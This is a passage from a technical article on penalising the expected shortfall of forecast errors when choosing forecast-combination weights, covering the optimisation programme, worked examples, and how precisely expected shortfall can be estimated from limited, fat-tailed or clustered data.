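To see why, hold the weights fixed and raise $c$ slightly. The first term rises by the same amount, while the excess of every loss above $c$ shrinks. If $n$ losses lie above $c$ and $k = T(1-\beta)$ is the number of periods in the tail, the slope of $F$ is $1 - n/k$. So $F$ falls as long as more than $k$ losses lie above the threshold and rises once fewer than $k$ do. It reaches its minimum at $c = L_{(m+1)}$, the sample VaR, where $m$ is the whole part of $k$. Substituting this value gives

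$$L_{(m+1)} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(L_{(j)} - L_{(m+1)}\big) = \frac{1}{k}\Big[L_{(1)}+\dots+L_{(m)} + (k-m)L_{(m+1)}\Big],$$

which is the sample formula for ES, including the fractional term.

For the twenty absolute errors listed in the first section, with $\beta = 0.90$ and two periods in the tail, $F$ is 5.9 at $c = 1$, 4.75 at $c = 2$, 4.75 at $c = 3.5$ and 5.5 at $c = 5$. $F$ is flat between 2 and 3.5 because exactly two losses lie above any threshold in that range. The minimum, 4.75, equals the ES found earlier by sorting.

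The original proof assumed that losses vary continuously. In their later paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev extended it to any distribution, including the distribution of a record of past losses, and added that no such formula holds for the shortcut definitions of ES described earlier.

A wrong threshold can only overstate ES. One can therefore minimise over the weights and the threshold together, and the right threshold comes out along with the weights:

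$$\min_{w,\,c} \;\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_t(w) + \lambda F(w,c).$$

If the loss is convex in the error, this expression is jointly convex in $w$ and $c$, even when some weights are negative. The previous section's bound on a combination's ES, by contrast, relies on the weights being non-negative.

### The programme for a solver

The plus sign in $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ still puts kinks in the problem. Slack variables remove them. Let $v_t$ stand for the absolute error of the combination in period $t$ and $u_t$ for its excess over the threshold. With absolute error as the loss, the problem becomes

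$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{w,\,c,\,u,\,v}\quad & \frac{1}{T}\sum_t v_t + \lambda\Big(c + \frac{1}{T(1-\beta)}\sum_t u_t\Big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v_t \ge \textstyle\sum_i w_i e_{i,t}, \qquad v_t \ge -\sum_i w_i e_{i,t},\\
& u_t \ge v_t - c, \qquad u_t \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } t,\\
& \textstyle\sum_i w_i = 1, \qquad w_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every } i.
\end{aligned}$$

Inequalities are enough because the objective pushes every $v_t$ and $u_t$ down until it meets a constraint. The objective and constraints are linear, so any linear-programming solver can solve the problem. With five forecasts and 200 periods, it has 406 unknowns, which is very small by current standards.

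Using squared error in the average changes the first term of the objective to $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left(\sum_i w_i e_{i,t}\right)^2$. With the tail still in absolute error, the problem is a quadratic programme, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. If the tail uses squared error as well, the constraint $u_t \ge \left(\sum_i w_i e_{i,t}\right)^2 - c$ is also quadratic. An ordinary quadratic-programming solver cannot take this constraint, but the problem is still convex, and a solver that accepts second-order cone constraints can handle it.

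Other losses need only small changes. If the tail penalty applies to the signed error, the constraint is $u_t \ge \sum_i w_i e_{i,t} - c$. If it applies to the loss relative to a benchmark with loss $b_t$, the constraint is $u_t \ge v_t - b_t - c$.

Portfolio software can already do most of this calculation, but it measures losses in one direction only. A forecaster who enters errors as if they were returns will penalise shortages and ignore surpluses, or the reverse. To penalise both, the forecaster can enter every period twice, with all the signs reversed the second time, and halve the tail size. The worst 5% of the doubled list are then the worst 10% of the absolute errors. This works only for minimising ES by itself, because the doubled errors always average zero, which makes the software's average term meaningless.

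The optimal $c$ may differ from VaR because $F$ can be flat at its minimum. In that case, VaR is the largest loss that does not exceed $c$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the objective does not depend on $c$ or $u_t$, so the solver can return any feasible values for them, and the bracket in the objective can be far from ES. It is safer to take only the weights from the solver and compute ES from the resulting losses.

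### Two forecasts over ten periods

Suppose the errors of two forecasts, A and B, were as follows.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

Forecast A is usually close but misses badly in one period, while forecast B is mediocre nearly all the time. Their mean squared errors are almost the same, 7.2 for A and 7.6 for B.

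Let $w$ be A's weight. The squared errors of A sum to 72, those of B to 76, and the products of the two errors to 16, so the combination's mean squared error is

$$7.2w^2 + 7.6(1-w)^2 + 3.2w(1-w) = 11.6w^2 - 12w + 7.6.$$

At $\beta = 0.9$ the tail is the single worst period. As long as $w$ is at least 1/8, that is period 10, where the combined error is $8w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 6w$. The criterion is therefore

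$$11.6w^2 - 12w + 7.6 + \lambda(2+6w)^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{12 - 24\lambda}{23.2 + 72\lambda}.$$

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Weight on A | Mean loss | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 4.50 | 26.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 4.65 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 4.97 | 15.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 5.73 | 9.9 |
| 0.276 or more | 0.125 | 6.28 | 7.6 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the mean loss is about 10% higher than without a penalty and ES is 42% lower, though all of that reduction in ES comes from one observation. As the penalty grows, each unit of reduction in ES adds more to the mean loss. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.15 to the mean loss and lowers ES by 6.5, while the last step in the table adds 0.55 and lowers ES by only 2.4.

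A's weight never falls below 1/8, whatever the penalty. At a weight of 1/8, periods 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 all have an absolute error of 2.75. Moving weight from A to B would increase the error in four of these periods, and moving it from B to A would increase the error in period 10. Even someone who cared only about the tail would keep some weight on A, because B alone has an ES of 9. B alone also has a higher mean loss.

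With absolute error in both terms, A's weight on the same data stays at 0.75 as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.3, then drops to 0.125. Between those two weights, the mean loss and ES are both linear in $w$, so the criterion has its minimum at one end or the other, and a tiny change in $\lambda$ can move most of the weight. Solutions to linear programmes often jump in this way. Using squared error in the mean loss makes the weight change gradually.

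### A cap on the tail instead of a penalty

A forecaster may find it easier to name a tolerable ES than a rate of exchange. The problem is then to minimise the average loss subject to $\text{ES} \le \omega$, where $\omega$ is the cap. In the programme, the bracket multiplied by $\lambda$ leaves the objective and becomes the constraint

$$c + \frac{1}{T(1-\beta)}\sum_t u_t \le \omega.$$

The penalised and capped versions trace out the same frontier of mean loss against ES, where no change in the weights can lower one without raising the other. Any solution of the penalised problem also solves the capped problem with $\omega$ set to the ES it achieved. Conversely, a binding cap has an implicit $\lambda$, which most solvers report as the constraint's multiplier or shadow price. The table above shows such a frontier, and plotting one before choosing a penalty is a good way to see how much mean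 loss rises as ES falls.

In practice, though, a cap can select weights that a penalty skips. In the absolute-error version of the example, a cap of 5 gives equal weights, which are not the unique solution for any value of $\lambda$. A cap can also be impossible to meet, whereas the penalized problem always has a solution. With squared error in the same example, no non-negative weights bring ES below 7.56, so a cap of 7 is infeasible. Several caps can apply at once, such as one on the worst 10% of periods and a looser one on the worst 2%. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, use multiple caps to shape the distribution of a portfolio's profits and losses.

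The later paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev includes an application close to forecast combination. They chose holdings in 30 stocks to track the S&P 100 share index, so the relative gap between index and portfolio corresponds to the forecast error. They minimised the average absolute gap over 600 days, with a cap on the ES, at level $\beta = 0.9$, of the portfolio's shortfall below the index. They then followed each portfolio for the next 100 days.

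| Cap on ES | Average gap, 600 fitting days | Average gap, next 100 days | ES, next 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (not binding) | 0.72% | 2.73% | 4.89% |
| 1.0% | 0.83% | 1.65% | 3.89% |
| 0.5% | 1.11% | 0.86% | 2.63% |
| 0.3% | 1.28% | 0.79% | 2.17% |
| 0.1% | 1.48% | 0.80% | 1.89% |

Tightening the cap made the average gap worse on the fitting data, as it had to, but improved it on the new data. Each tightening also lowered ES on the new data. Even so, the portfolio built to keep ES at 0.1% had an ES of 1.89% over the next 100 days, nearly nineteen times as much. In several other datasets, the average gap on new data did not improve. Because a tracking gap tends to persist from one day to the next, 100 consecutive days also contain much less information than 100 independent tests would.

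The same experiment shows why the exact definition of ES matters more after optimisation than before it. At a cap of 0.5%, 14 of the 600 days had exactly the same gap, at the threshold. The 60-day tail consisted of the 54 days above the threshold and 6 of the 14 tied days. The correct ES was 0.5%, but averaging all losses at or above the threshold gave 0.46%, and averaging only those above it gave 0.54%. Such ties would be a coincidence in raw data, but the optimisation creates them by pushing the worst losses down until they equal others, as with the five tied periods in the small example.

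A renewable-energy producer that sells tomorrow's output in advance can lose heavily in the hours when actual output is far from the contracted amount. *Risk-Averse Optimal Combining Forecasts for Renewable Energy Trading Under CVaR Assessment* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies the penalised form directly to forecasts for such producers, choosing the combination weights that minimise the mean squared error plus the CVaR of large errors. In case studies on real-world data, this reduced the extreme errors, the imbalance between contracted and actual energy, the cost of that imbalance, and the mean error. Unpenalised weights already have the lowest mean squared error available on the data used for fitting, so the reduction in mean error must come from new data, as in the index-tracking example, or from a comparison with some other way of combining.

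At the far end of the frontier, the criterion no longer includes the average. *Minimum CVaR*, a worked example from the portfolio-software library skfolio, minimises expected shortfall alone for 20 large US stocks, with prices from 1990 to 2022. The programme gave eight of the stocks practically no weight. In the last third of the data, which it had not used to set the weights, the average loss on the worst 5% of days was 2.17%, compared with 2.51% for equal weights. But the mean daily return was also lower, at 0.052% rather than 0.069%. For a forecaster, the equivalent would be a larger error on ordinary days.

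### The penalty as extra weight on bad periods

There is a second way to write ES, as a maximum instead of a minimum. Give each period a weight $q_t$, let the weights sum to one, and look for the weights that make the average loss as large as possible:

$$\text{ES}_\beta = \max_q \sum_t q_t L_t \qquad \text{with } \sum_t q_t = 1 \text{ and } 0 \le q_t \le \frac{1}{T(1-\beta)}.$$

A period's normal share of the weight is $1/T$, so the limit is $1/(1-\beta)$ times normal, or twenty times at $\beta = 0.95$. The weighted average is as bad as possible when the worst period gets the maximum weight, then the next worst, and so on until no weight is left. This reproduces the sample formula for ES, where the fractional term is for the last period, which gets only the remaining weight. Rockafellar's tutorial prints the limit as $1/\alpha$, but its notation requires $1/(1-\alpha)$. At a level of 0.95,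 the printed limit would allow a period to count only 1.05 times its normal share, and "ES" would be hardly more than the mean.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the corresponding limits for a mixture of the average and ES. In terms of $\lambda$, every period keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its normal share, and none gets more than

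$$\frac{1 + \lambda/(1-\beta)}{1+\lambda}$$

times that share. A period wholly in the tail therefore counts $1 + \lambda/(1-\beta)$ times as much as one outside it. This ratio is a better guide to the force of a penalty than $\lambda$ alone. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$ it is 2. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.95$ it is 21.

The two-forecast example confirms the first figure. If period 10 counts twice and the others once, ordinary least squares minimises

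$$8w^2 + 72(1-w)^2 + 2(2+6w)^2,$$

which gives $w = 96/304 \approx 0.32$, the same as the penalised criterion at $\lambda = 0.1$. One could not have started from least squares, however, because which periods deserve the extra weight depends on the answer.

On this reading, the penalty is a precaution against a future with more bad periods than the past. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey methods that choose the best decision under the worst distribution in some set. They credit Artzner and colleagues, and a later paper by Delbaen, with showing that every coherent risk measure is, under a mild technical condition, a worst-case average over some set of distributions. The set for ES includes distributions in which a recorded crisis is more frequent, but none with a crisis that is missing from the record.

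The maximum form also shows why a low tail level is no substitute for a small $\lambda$ as a way to penalise large errors mildly. Minimising ES alone at, say, $\beta = 0.05$ minimises the average loss over all but the best 5% of periods. Gotoh and colleagues show that, for a tail this wide, the difference between ES and the average depends on the gap between the average loss and the smallest one. For a given average, a combination therefore scores worse if it had an exceptionally good period. Mixing the average with ES at a high $\beta$ makes the penalty depend on the spread of the bad outcomes instead.

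### When the penalty changes nothing

As noted in the first section, a tail penalty does not change the weights if the errors are jointly normal with mean zero. The same holds for the wider family of elliptical distributions, whose density is constant along ellipses (ellipsoids in higher dimensions). This family includes the multivariate Student $t$ distribution, which has much fatter tails than the normal.

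If errors with mean zero and a finite covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are jointly elliptical, every weighted sum of them has the same distribution apart from its scale:

$$\sum_i w_i e_i = s(w)\,Z, \qquad s(w) = \sqrt{w'\Sigma w},$$

where the distribution of $Z$ does not depend on the weights. For absolute error, the criterion is then

$$s(w)\,\big(\text{E}|Z| + \lambda\,\text{ES}_\beta(|Z|)\big).$$

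The bracket does not depend on $w$, so the best weights are the minimum-variance weights, which minimize $s(w)$. Squared error only replaces $s(w)$ with $s(w)^2$, so the best weights are the same under either loss and for any $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

Fat tails alone do not justify a penalty. In a multivariate $t$ distribution, turbulent periods magnify all the errors together and leave their correlations unchanged, so the combination that is best in calm periods is also best in turbulent ones. This result requires the errors to be jointly elliptical, which two independent $t$-distributed errors are not. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, trace common mistakes about correlation to the assumption that what holds for elliptical distributions also holds for others.

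Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their method on simulated normal returns for three assets whose minimum-variance portfolio they had already computed. A forecaster can check code the same way. With a very long series of simulated normal errors, the weights should barely move as $\lambda$ rises.

The condition fails when a forecast is biased. Suppose one forecast is always too low by exactly 1, and another is unbiased with normal errors of standard deviation 1. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but at $\beta = 0.95$ the ES of the squared errors is 1 for the biased forecast and 5.6 for the unbiased one. The two get equal weights without a penalty, and the biased forecast gets more weight with one. It would be better to add 1 to the biased forecast, which makes it perfect. It is sensible to correct known biases before weighting, so that a source does not gain weight because its errors are constant.

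Differences in tail shape also matter. A and B above had nearly equal mean squared errors, but their worst squared errors were 64 and 9.

In the remaining case, forecasts fail together but their correlations do not show it. Three hypothetical forecasts over 100 periods are all exact except in the periods shown.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
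| Second model | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Survey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |

All three are unbiased and uncorrelated, with the same variance, so the minimum-variance weights are a third each. But the two models always fail in the same periods, and half the time in the same direction. With equal weights, the worst two periods have a squared error of 44.4. A penalty on the worst 2% of periods, with $\lambda$ as low as 0.02, moves the weights to a quarter for each model and a half for the survey. This in effect treats the two models as one source, which they roughly are in a crisis. ES falls to 25, and the mean squared error rises only from 1.33 to 1.5.

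### The cost for probability forecasts

Penalising the ES of Brier scores pulls probabilities towards 0.5. The Brier score alone is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Adding the ES of the score removes this property.

Take an event with a probability of 0.9 and let $r$ be the reported probability. The loss is $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it does not. At $\beta = 0.9$ the tail is the worst 10% of cases. For any $r$ above 0.5, those are exactly the cases in which the event fails to happen, so ES is $r^2$. The expected criterion is

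$$0.9(1-r)^2 + 0.1r^2 + \lambda r^2,$$

and its minimum is at

$$r = \frac{0.9}{1+\lambda}.$$

The best report is therefore 0.82 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.6 at $\lambda = 0.5$. At $\lambda = 0.8$ it reaches 0.5 and stays there for any stronger penalty, because below 0.5 the tail would consist of cases in which the event does happen. Under the earlier reweighting, the penalty makes failures count for more, so the best report is the probability the event would have if failures were that much more common.

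Combination weights can favour cautious sources, although they cannot change a report at will. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives a probability of 0.9 every time, and another knows nothing and always gives 0.5. With no penalty, the first forecaster gets all the weight. The ignorant forecaster gets about 20% of the weight at $\lambda = 0.1$, about 64% at $\lambda = 0.4$, and all of it at $\lambda = 0.8$.

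The distortion depends on the event's probability. For an event with a probability of 0.7, the best report is already 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.4$. For one with a probability of 0.99, the best report is still 0.95 at $\lambda = 0.8$, because failures are too rare to fill the tail.

The distortion shrinks if a period's loss is the average score over many events. With 100 independent events per period, each with a probability of 0.9, the worst 10% of periods average about 15.5 failures, not 100. The best report at $\lambda = 0.8$ is then about 0.88 instead of 0.5. A tail penalty on monthly averages therefore distorts honest probabilities much less than one on single questions, and it still penalizes a combination that has disastrous months. If the events in a month tend to fail together, the worst months have more failures and some of the distortion returns.

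## How precisely expected shortfall can be estimated

The ES in the weighting criterion is estimated from past losses. The estimate is noisy even for a single loss series whose weights were fixed in advance. At $\beta = 0.95$, a hundred periods contain only five tail observations. The estimate is the average of those five losses and doesn't depend on the size of the other 95, as long as they are smaller.

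### The sampling variance

For independent losses and a large $T$, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{s^2 + \beta\,(\text{ES}-\text{VaR})^2}{T(1-\beta)},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the losses inside the tail. This follows from the formula for ES as a minimum over thresholds. Near its minimum the function is flat, so a small error in the threshold hardly matters and one can proceed as if the true VaR were known. The estimate is then an average of $T$ independent terms, $\text{VaR} + [L_t-\text{VaR}]_+/(1-\beta)$. The excess $[L_t-\text{VaR}]_+$ is zero with probability $\beta$, and otherwise has mean $\text{ES}-\text{VaR}$ and variance $s^2$. Its overall variance is therefore $(1-\beta)\left[s^2+\beta(\text{ES}-\text{VaR})^2\right]$, and dividing by $T(1-\beta)^2$ gives the formula.

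The denominator is the number of tail observations. The second term in the numerator accounts for chance variation in the number of losses beyond the true VaR. That number averages five in a hundred periods, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so a record with two or eight such losses is not unusual.

For standard normal losses at $\beta = 0.95$, VaR is 1.645, ES is 2.063 and $s^2$ is 0.138. The second term is 0.166. With $T = 100$, the variance is $(0.138+0.166)/5 = 0.061$, so the standard error is about 0.25, or 12% of ES. The standard deviation estimated from the same 100 losses has a standard error of about 7%. Reducing the standard error of ES to 5% would take about 570 periods, or nearly 48 years of monthly forecasts.

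The losses in this example are signed errors. If the errors are normal and the loss is instead the absolute error, the relative standard error of the expected shortfall estimate is 10%. For squared error it is 20%, because squaring makes the tail heavier.

Fat tails make the estimate much less precise. Martin and Zhang, in *Nonparametric versus parametric expected shortfall*, drew 1,000 samples from a normal distribution and 1,000 from each of several Student $t$ distributions, whose tails get fatter as the degrees of freedom fall. The table gives their standard errors for $T = 100$ and $\beta = 0.95$, also expressed as percentages of the true ES. The last column is for an ES calculated from a $t$ distribution fitted to the sample.

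| Distribution of losses | True ES | Standard error, raw data | Standard error, fitted $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.06 | 0.24 (12%) | 0.18 (9%) |
| $t$, 10 degrees of freedom | 2.41 | 0.35 (15%) | 0.27 (11%) |
| $t$, 5 degrees of freedom | 2.89 | 0.58 (20%) | 0.45 (16%) |
| $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.87 | 1.25 (32%) | 0.78 (20%) |

The large-sample formula gives 1.30 for the bottom row, close to the simulated 1.25. It also implies that estimating expected shortfall with an error of 5% would take about 4,500 periods.

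### When the variance is infinite

The formula does not hold if the losses have infinite variance. In many fat-tailed distributions, the share of losses larger than $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\alpha}$ for large $x$, where $\alpha$ is called the tail index. The variance is finite only if $\alpha$ is above 2, and the mean only if $\alpha$ is above 1. For a Student $t$ distribution, $\alpha$ equals the degrees of freedom.

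Squaring the errors halves the tail index. If the errors follow a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, absolute errors have a tail index of 3 and finite variance, while squared errors have a tail index of 1.5 and infinite variance. The ES of the squared errors still exists, but the typical estimation error shrinks with the cube root of $T$ instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. Software will still report a standard error, because any finite sample has a finite variance, but it means little. Switching to absolute error solves this problem, but dropping the tail penalty does not, because the mean squared error has the same problem.

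With five degrees of freedom, the squared errors have a finite variance but a tail index of only 2.5. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, simulated losses with that index. With 300 observations and $\beta = 0.90$, which leaves thirty in the tail, the standard error of ES was 20% and 99% of the estimates lay between 0.68 and 1.76 times the true value. At $\beta = 0.99$, which leaves three in the tail, the standard error was 56% and the range was 0.42 to 3.42. The range is so asymmetric that the usual interval of two standard errors either way would be misleading.

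### Estimates that are too low, and too confident

ES estimated from raw data is also slightly too low on average. The sample version of the threshold formula would be right on average if it used the true VaR as the threshold. But the estimate uses the threshold that minimizes the formula in that sample, so it is never higher than it would be at the true VaR. The downward bias is about $\beta/(2Tf)$, where $f$ is the density of the losses at VaR. For $T=100$ and $\beta = 0.95$, this is 0.05 for normal losses and 0.10 for $t$ losses with three degrees of freedom, or 2% and 3% of ES.

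That is small next to standard errors of 12% and 32%, but it is an average. With fat tails, most records contain no really extreme loss and give an estimate that is too low, while the few that contain one give an estimate that is far too high.

Records that understate ES also tend to understate its standard error, because they lack the extreme losses that would have widened the tail. When Martin and Zhang put sample values into the variance formula at $T = 100$ and $\beta = 0.95$, the standard errors were 17% too small for normal losses and 31% too small for $t$ losses with three degrees of freedom. For a 5% tail, they consider the formula safe only with at least about 400 observations and a small upward correction. The formula gives no usable standard error when the tail holds only one observation.

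The formula is rough for a short record such as the twenty absolute errors from the first section. At $\beta = 0.90$, ES is 4.75 and VaR can be any value from 2.0 to 3.5. The standard error is 2.0 if VaR is taken as 2.0, and 1.2 if it is taken as 3.5.

### Bad periods that come together

These estimates assume that losses are independent, but forecast errors often are not independent. A recession can produce five bad quarters in a row, and a tail made up of those quarters provides closer to one independent observation than five. In the extreme case where every loss lasted for five periods, a hundred periods would contain only twenty independent losses, and the standard error for normal losses would rise from 12% to about 27%.

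Some clustering arises because forecast periods overlap. If someone predicts growth over the next four quarters and makes a new forecast every quarter, consecutive errors share three quarters. In an earlier version of *Why risk is so hard to measure*, Danielsson and Zhou (2016) showed that for sums of $H$ independent fat-tailed shocks, overlapping windows multiply the variance of estimated VaR and ES by $H$ in large samples. For the growth forecasts, $H$ is four, so the standard error doubles.

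Errors that come in calm and turbulent spells can be uncorrelated even though their sizes are correlated, so checking the signed errors for autocorrelation is not enough. Martin and Zhang recommend estimating the standard error from the series of influence values, which for ES means the excesses over VaR, and correcting for their correlation over time. This correction needs a record with several separate bad spells, because no formula can estimate how often crises occur from a record that contains only one.

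### The influence of one extreme loss

If someone adds one more loss $z$ to a long record of $T$ losses, estimated ES changes by roughly

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{[z-\text{VaR}]_+}{1-\beta} - (\text{ES}-\text{VaR})\right).$$

The expression in the large brackets is called the influence function. It is a small negative constant for losses below VaR and rises linearly without limit for losses above it. Adding a loss of 10 to a hundred standard normal losses raises ES at $\beta = 0.95$ from about 2.1 to 3.7, and adding a loss of 20 instead would raise it to 5.7. VaR rises by only about 0.09 in both cases.

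Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, showed the difference on 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio. At the 99% level, VaR was 8.9 million and ES was 9.3 million. But when they added a single scenario and made it steadily worse, ES kept rising and VaR did not. More generally, they proved that no subadditive risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles can be robustly estimated from raw data. An estimate is robust in this sense if a small change in the distribution of losses can only slightly change the distribution of the estimates.

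This is a demanding standard, and Cont and colleagues acknowledge that even the sample mean fails it if every kind of small change is allowed. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that the classical notion is unsuitable for measuring risk and propose an index that grades measures by their degree of robustness. Their argument is reasonable for a tail penalty, because someone who adds one wants large misses to count. The sensitivity is a problem when a large miss is a typing error or will never recur, so it is worth checking each of the five or ten losses in the tail before relying on their average.

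### Is value at risk easier to estimate?

Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, found that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. Danielsson and Zhou derived how much less accurate ES is for fat-tailed losses. As the tail level becomes more extreme, the variance of estimated ES, relative to its true value, approaches

$$\frac{2(\alpha-1)}{\alpha-2}$$

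times that of VaR at the same level. The ratio is 4 at a tail index of 3 and never falls below 2.

At ordinary tail levels the gap is smaller and can vanish. For a hundred normal losses at $\beta=0.95$, the large-sample standard error is 13% for VaR and 12% for ES. For $t$ losses with three degrees of freedom, it is 20% for VaR and 34% for ES. Danielsson and Zhou found the same pattern in simulations that used 20 million samples of 300 observations for each row.

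| Tail index | Tail level $\beta$ | Standard error of VaR | Standard error of ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 18% | 22% |
| 2.5 | 0.90 | 11% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 0.99 | 33% | 56% |

The ranking was less clear on real data. They took daily returns on US stocks from 1926 to 2014, cut them into samples, and measured the uncertainty by redrawing blocks of days from each sample. At the 99% level, ES was less certain than VaR in samples of 5,000 days (9% against 7%) but more certain in samples of 300 days (16% against 21%). The second result is probably an artefact of redrawing, which can never produce a loss larger than the largest in the sample. A sample of 300 days has only three losses in its 1% tail, so much of the uncertainty about ES comes from larger losses that the sample doesn't contain.

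Comparing the two measures at the same level also puts ES at some disadvantage, because at a lower level it can use more observations and still reflect the extremes. The 2016 version compared ES at 97.5% with VaR at 99%, which give similar values for many distributions. With 300 observations, both had a standard error of 27% at a tail index of 3, while at an index of 4 the standard error was 19% for ES and 21% for VaR.

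Danielsson and Zhou suggest that users who need ES could estimate VaR and multiply it by a constant. This may be adequate for reporting the risk of a given portfolio, but it would not be for weighting forecasts, because a multiple of VaR has the same faults as VaR.

### Raw data, fitted distributions and extreme value theory

Averaging the worst recorded losses assumes that past and future losses come from the same distribution, though it assumes nothing about that distribution's shape. Goldberg, Hayes and Mahmoud (2011), in *Minimizing Shortfall*, object that financial returns rarely meet this condition because their volatility and correlations change over time. They therefore rescale old returns to current volatility. A forecaster could do the same with errors from calmer years, but would then have to estimate the volatility too.

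Fitting a distribution uses all the observations, not just those in the tail. In the table of simulations, fitting a $t$ distribution reduces the standard error from 0.24 to 0.18 for normal losses and from 1.25 to 0.78 for the fattest tails. If a forecaster knows that the errors are normal with mean zero, ES is 2.06 times their standard deviation, and its standard error falls to 7%.

If the assumed family of distributions is wrong, the ES estimate will have an error that more data cannot remove. A normal distribution fitted to a very long series of $t$ losses with three degrees of freedom gives an ES of 3.57 at $\beta = 0.95$, which is 8% too low. At $\beta = 0.99$ it gives 4.62, when the true value is 7.00. Goldberg and colleagues warn that the data may not be enough to tell one family from another, even when the choice materially changes the forecast. Under a joint normal distribution,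 a tail penalty would also have no effect on the choice of weights once biases are removed.

Cont and colleagues found that, in large samples, a loss's influence on ES estimated from a fitted normal distribution grows with the square of the loss, whereas its influence on ES estimated from raw data grows linearly. At $\beta = 0.95$, however, the influence is larger under the normal fit only for losses beyond about 18 standard deviations. With a fitted $t$ distribution, the influence grows only logarithmically. Martin and Zhang mainly object that both fits are roughly symmetric, so an unusually large gain raises the estimated risk of loss. For someone who penalises only shortages, one very large surplus would make the shortages look worse. This does not matter if the loss is the absolute error, because a large miss in either direction then belongs in the tail.

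Extreme value theory is a compromise that assumes a shape only for the tail. The usual assumption for fat-tailed losses is the power law described earlier. One estimates the tail index $\alpha$ from the largest losses, and VaR at a moderate level $\beta_1$ where observations are plentiful. One then extrapolates to a higher level $\beta_2$:

$$\text{VaR}_{\beta_2} \approx \text{VaR}_{\beta_1}\left(\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \text{ES}_{\beta_2} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\text{VaR}_{\beta_2}.$$

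For $t$ losses with three degrees of freedom, the multiplier in the second formula is 1.5. Multiplying the true VaR by 1.5 gives 6.81 at $\beta = 0.99$, which is 3% below the true ES. At $\beta = 0.95$ it gives 3.53, which is 9% too low, because the distribution follows a power law less closely nearer its centre.

The tail index is itself hard to estimate. The standard estimator, Hill's, has a standard error of about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$ when it uses the $k$ largest losses. With ten losses and a true index of 3, estimates one standard error below and above the true value give multipliers of 2.0 and 1.3. The method is therefore better suited to hourly or daily forecasts with thousands of errors than to a hundred monthly ones. It can also tolerate some clustering of losses. *Extreme Conditional Tail Moment Estimation under Dependence* develops an estimate for serially dependent losses with power-law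 tails. In simulations, this estimate was often more accurate than existing alternatives, including those that make no assumption about the tail.

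## How noise in the tail makes the weights unstable

So far the weights have been fixed, and noise has affected only the ES estimate. Noise also affects the weights when a forecaster chooses those with the lowest estimated ES, because the forecaster tends to pick weights that did well by chance in the few worst periods.

Suppose ten forecasts are equally good, with independent normal errors, and the forecaster keeps the one with the lowest ES over the past hundred periods. At $\beta = 0.95$, the estimated ES of each forecast's absolute errors has a standard error of 10%. The lowest of ten such estimates is typically about 1.5 standard errors below the true value, so the chosen forecast's estimated ES is about 15% too low.

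The same thing happens with weights. Let $\hat C(w)$ be the penalised criterion calculated from past data and $C(w)$ its true value. Let $\hat w$ be the weights that minimise $\hat C$, and $w^*$ the weights that minimise $C$. Then

$$\text{E}\,\hat C(\hat w) \;\le\; \text{E}\,\hat C(w^*) \;\le\; C(w^*) \;\le\; \text{E}\,C(\hat w).$$

The left-hand step holds because no weights have a lower estimated ES than $\hat w$ on the data used to choose $\hat w$. The middle step holds because the estimated ES of fixed weights is slightly too low on average. The right-hand step holds because no weights have a lower true ES than $w^*$. On average, the chosen combination therefore has an estimated ES below the true ES of the best possible combination, although its own true ES is higher.

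In large samples one can work out how much noise the penalty adds. Take two forecasts with independent normal errors of equal variance, and use squared error in both terms of the criterion. The best weights are a half each at any $\lambda$. The error in the estimated weight is roughly the noise in the criterion's slope divided by its curvature. A period in the tail contributes $1 + \lambda/(1-\beta)$ times its normal amount to the slope, which makes the slope noisier. The penalty also increases the curvature, but not by enough to compensate. Relative to weights fitted without a penalty, the variance of the estimated weight is

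$$\frac{1 + 2\lambda\kappa + \lambda^2\kappa/(1-\beta)}{(1+\lambda\kappa)^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ES of the squared errors divided by their mean, about 5.6 at $\beta = 0.95$.

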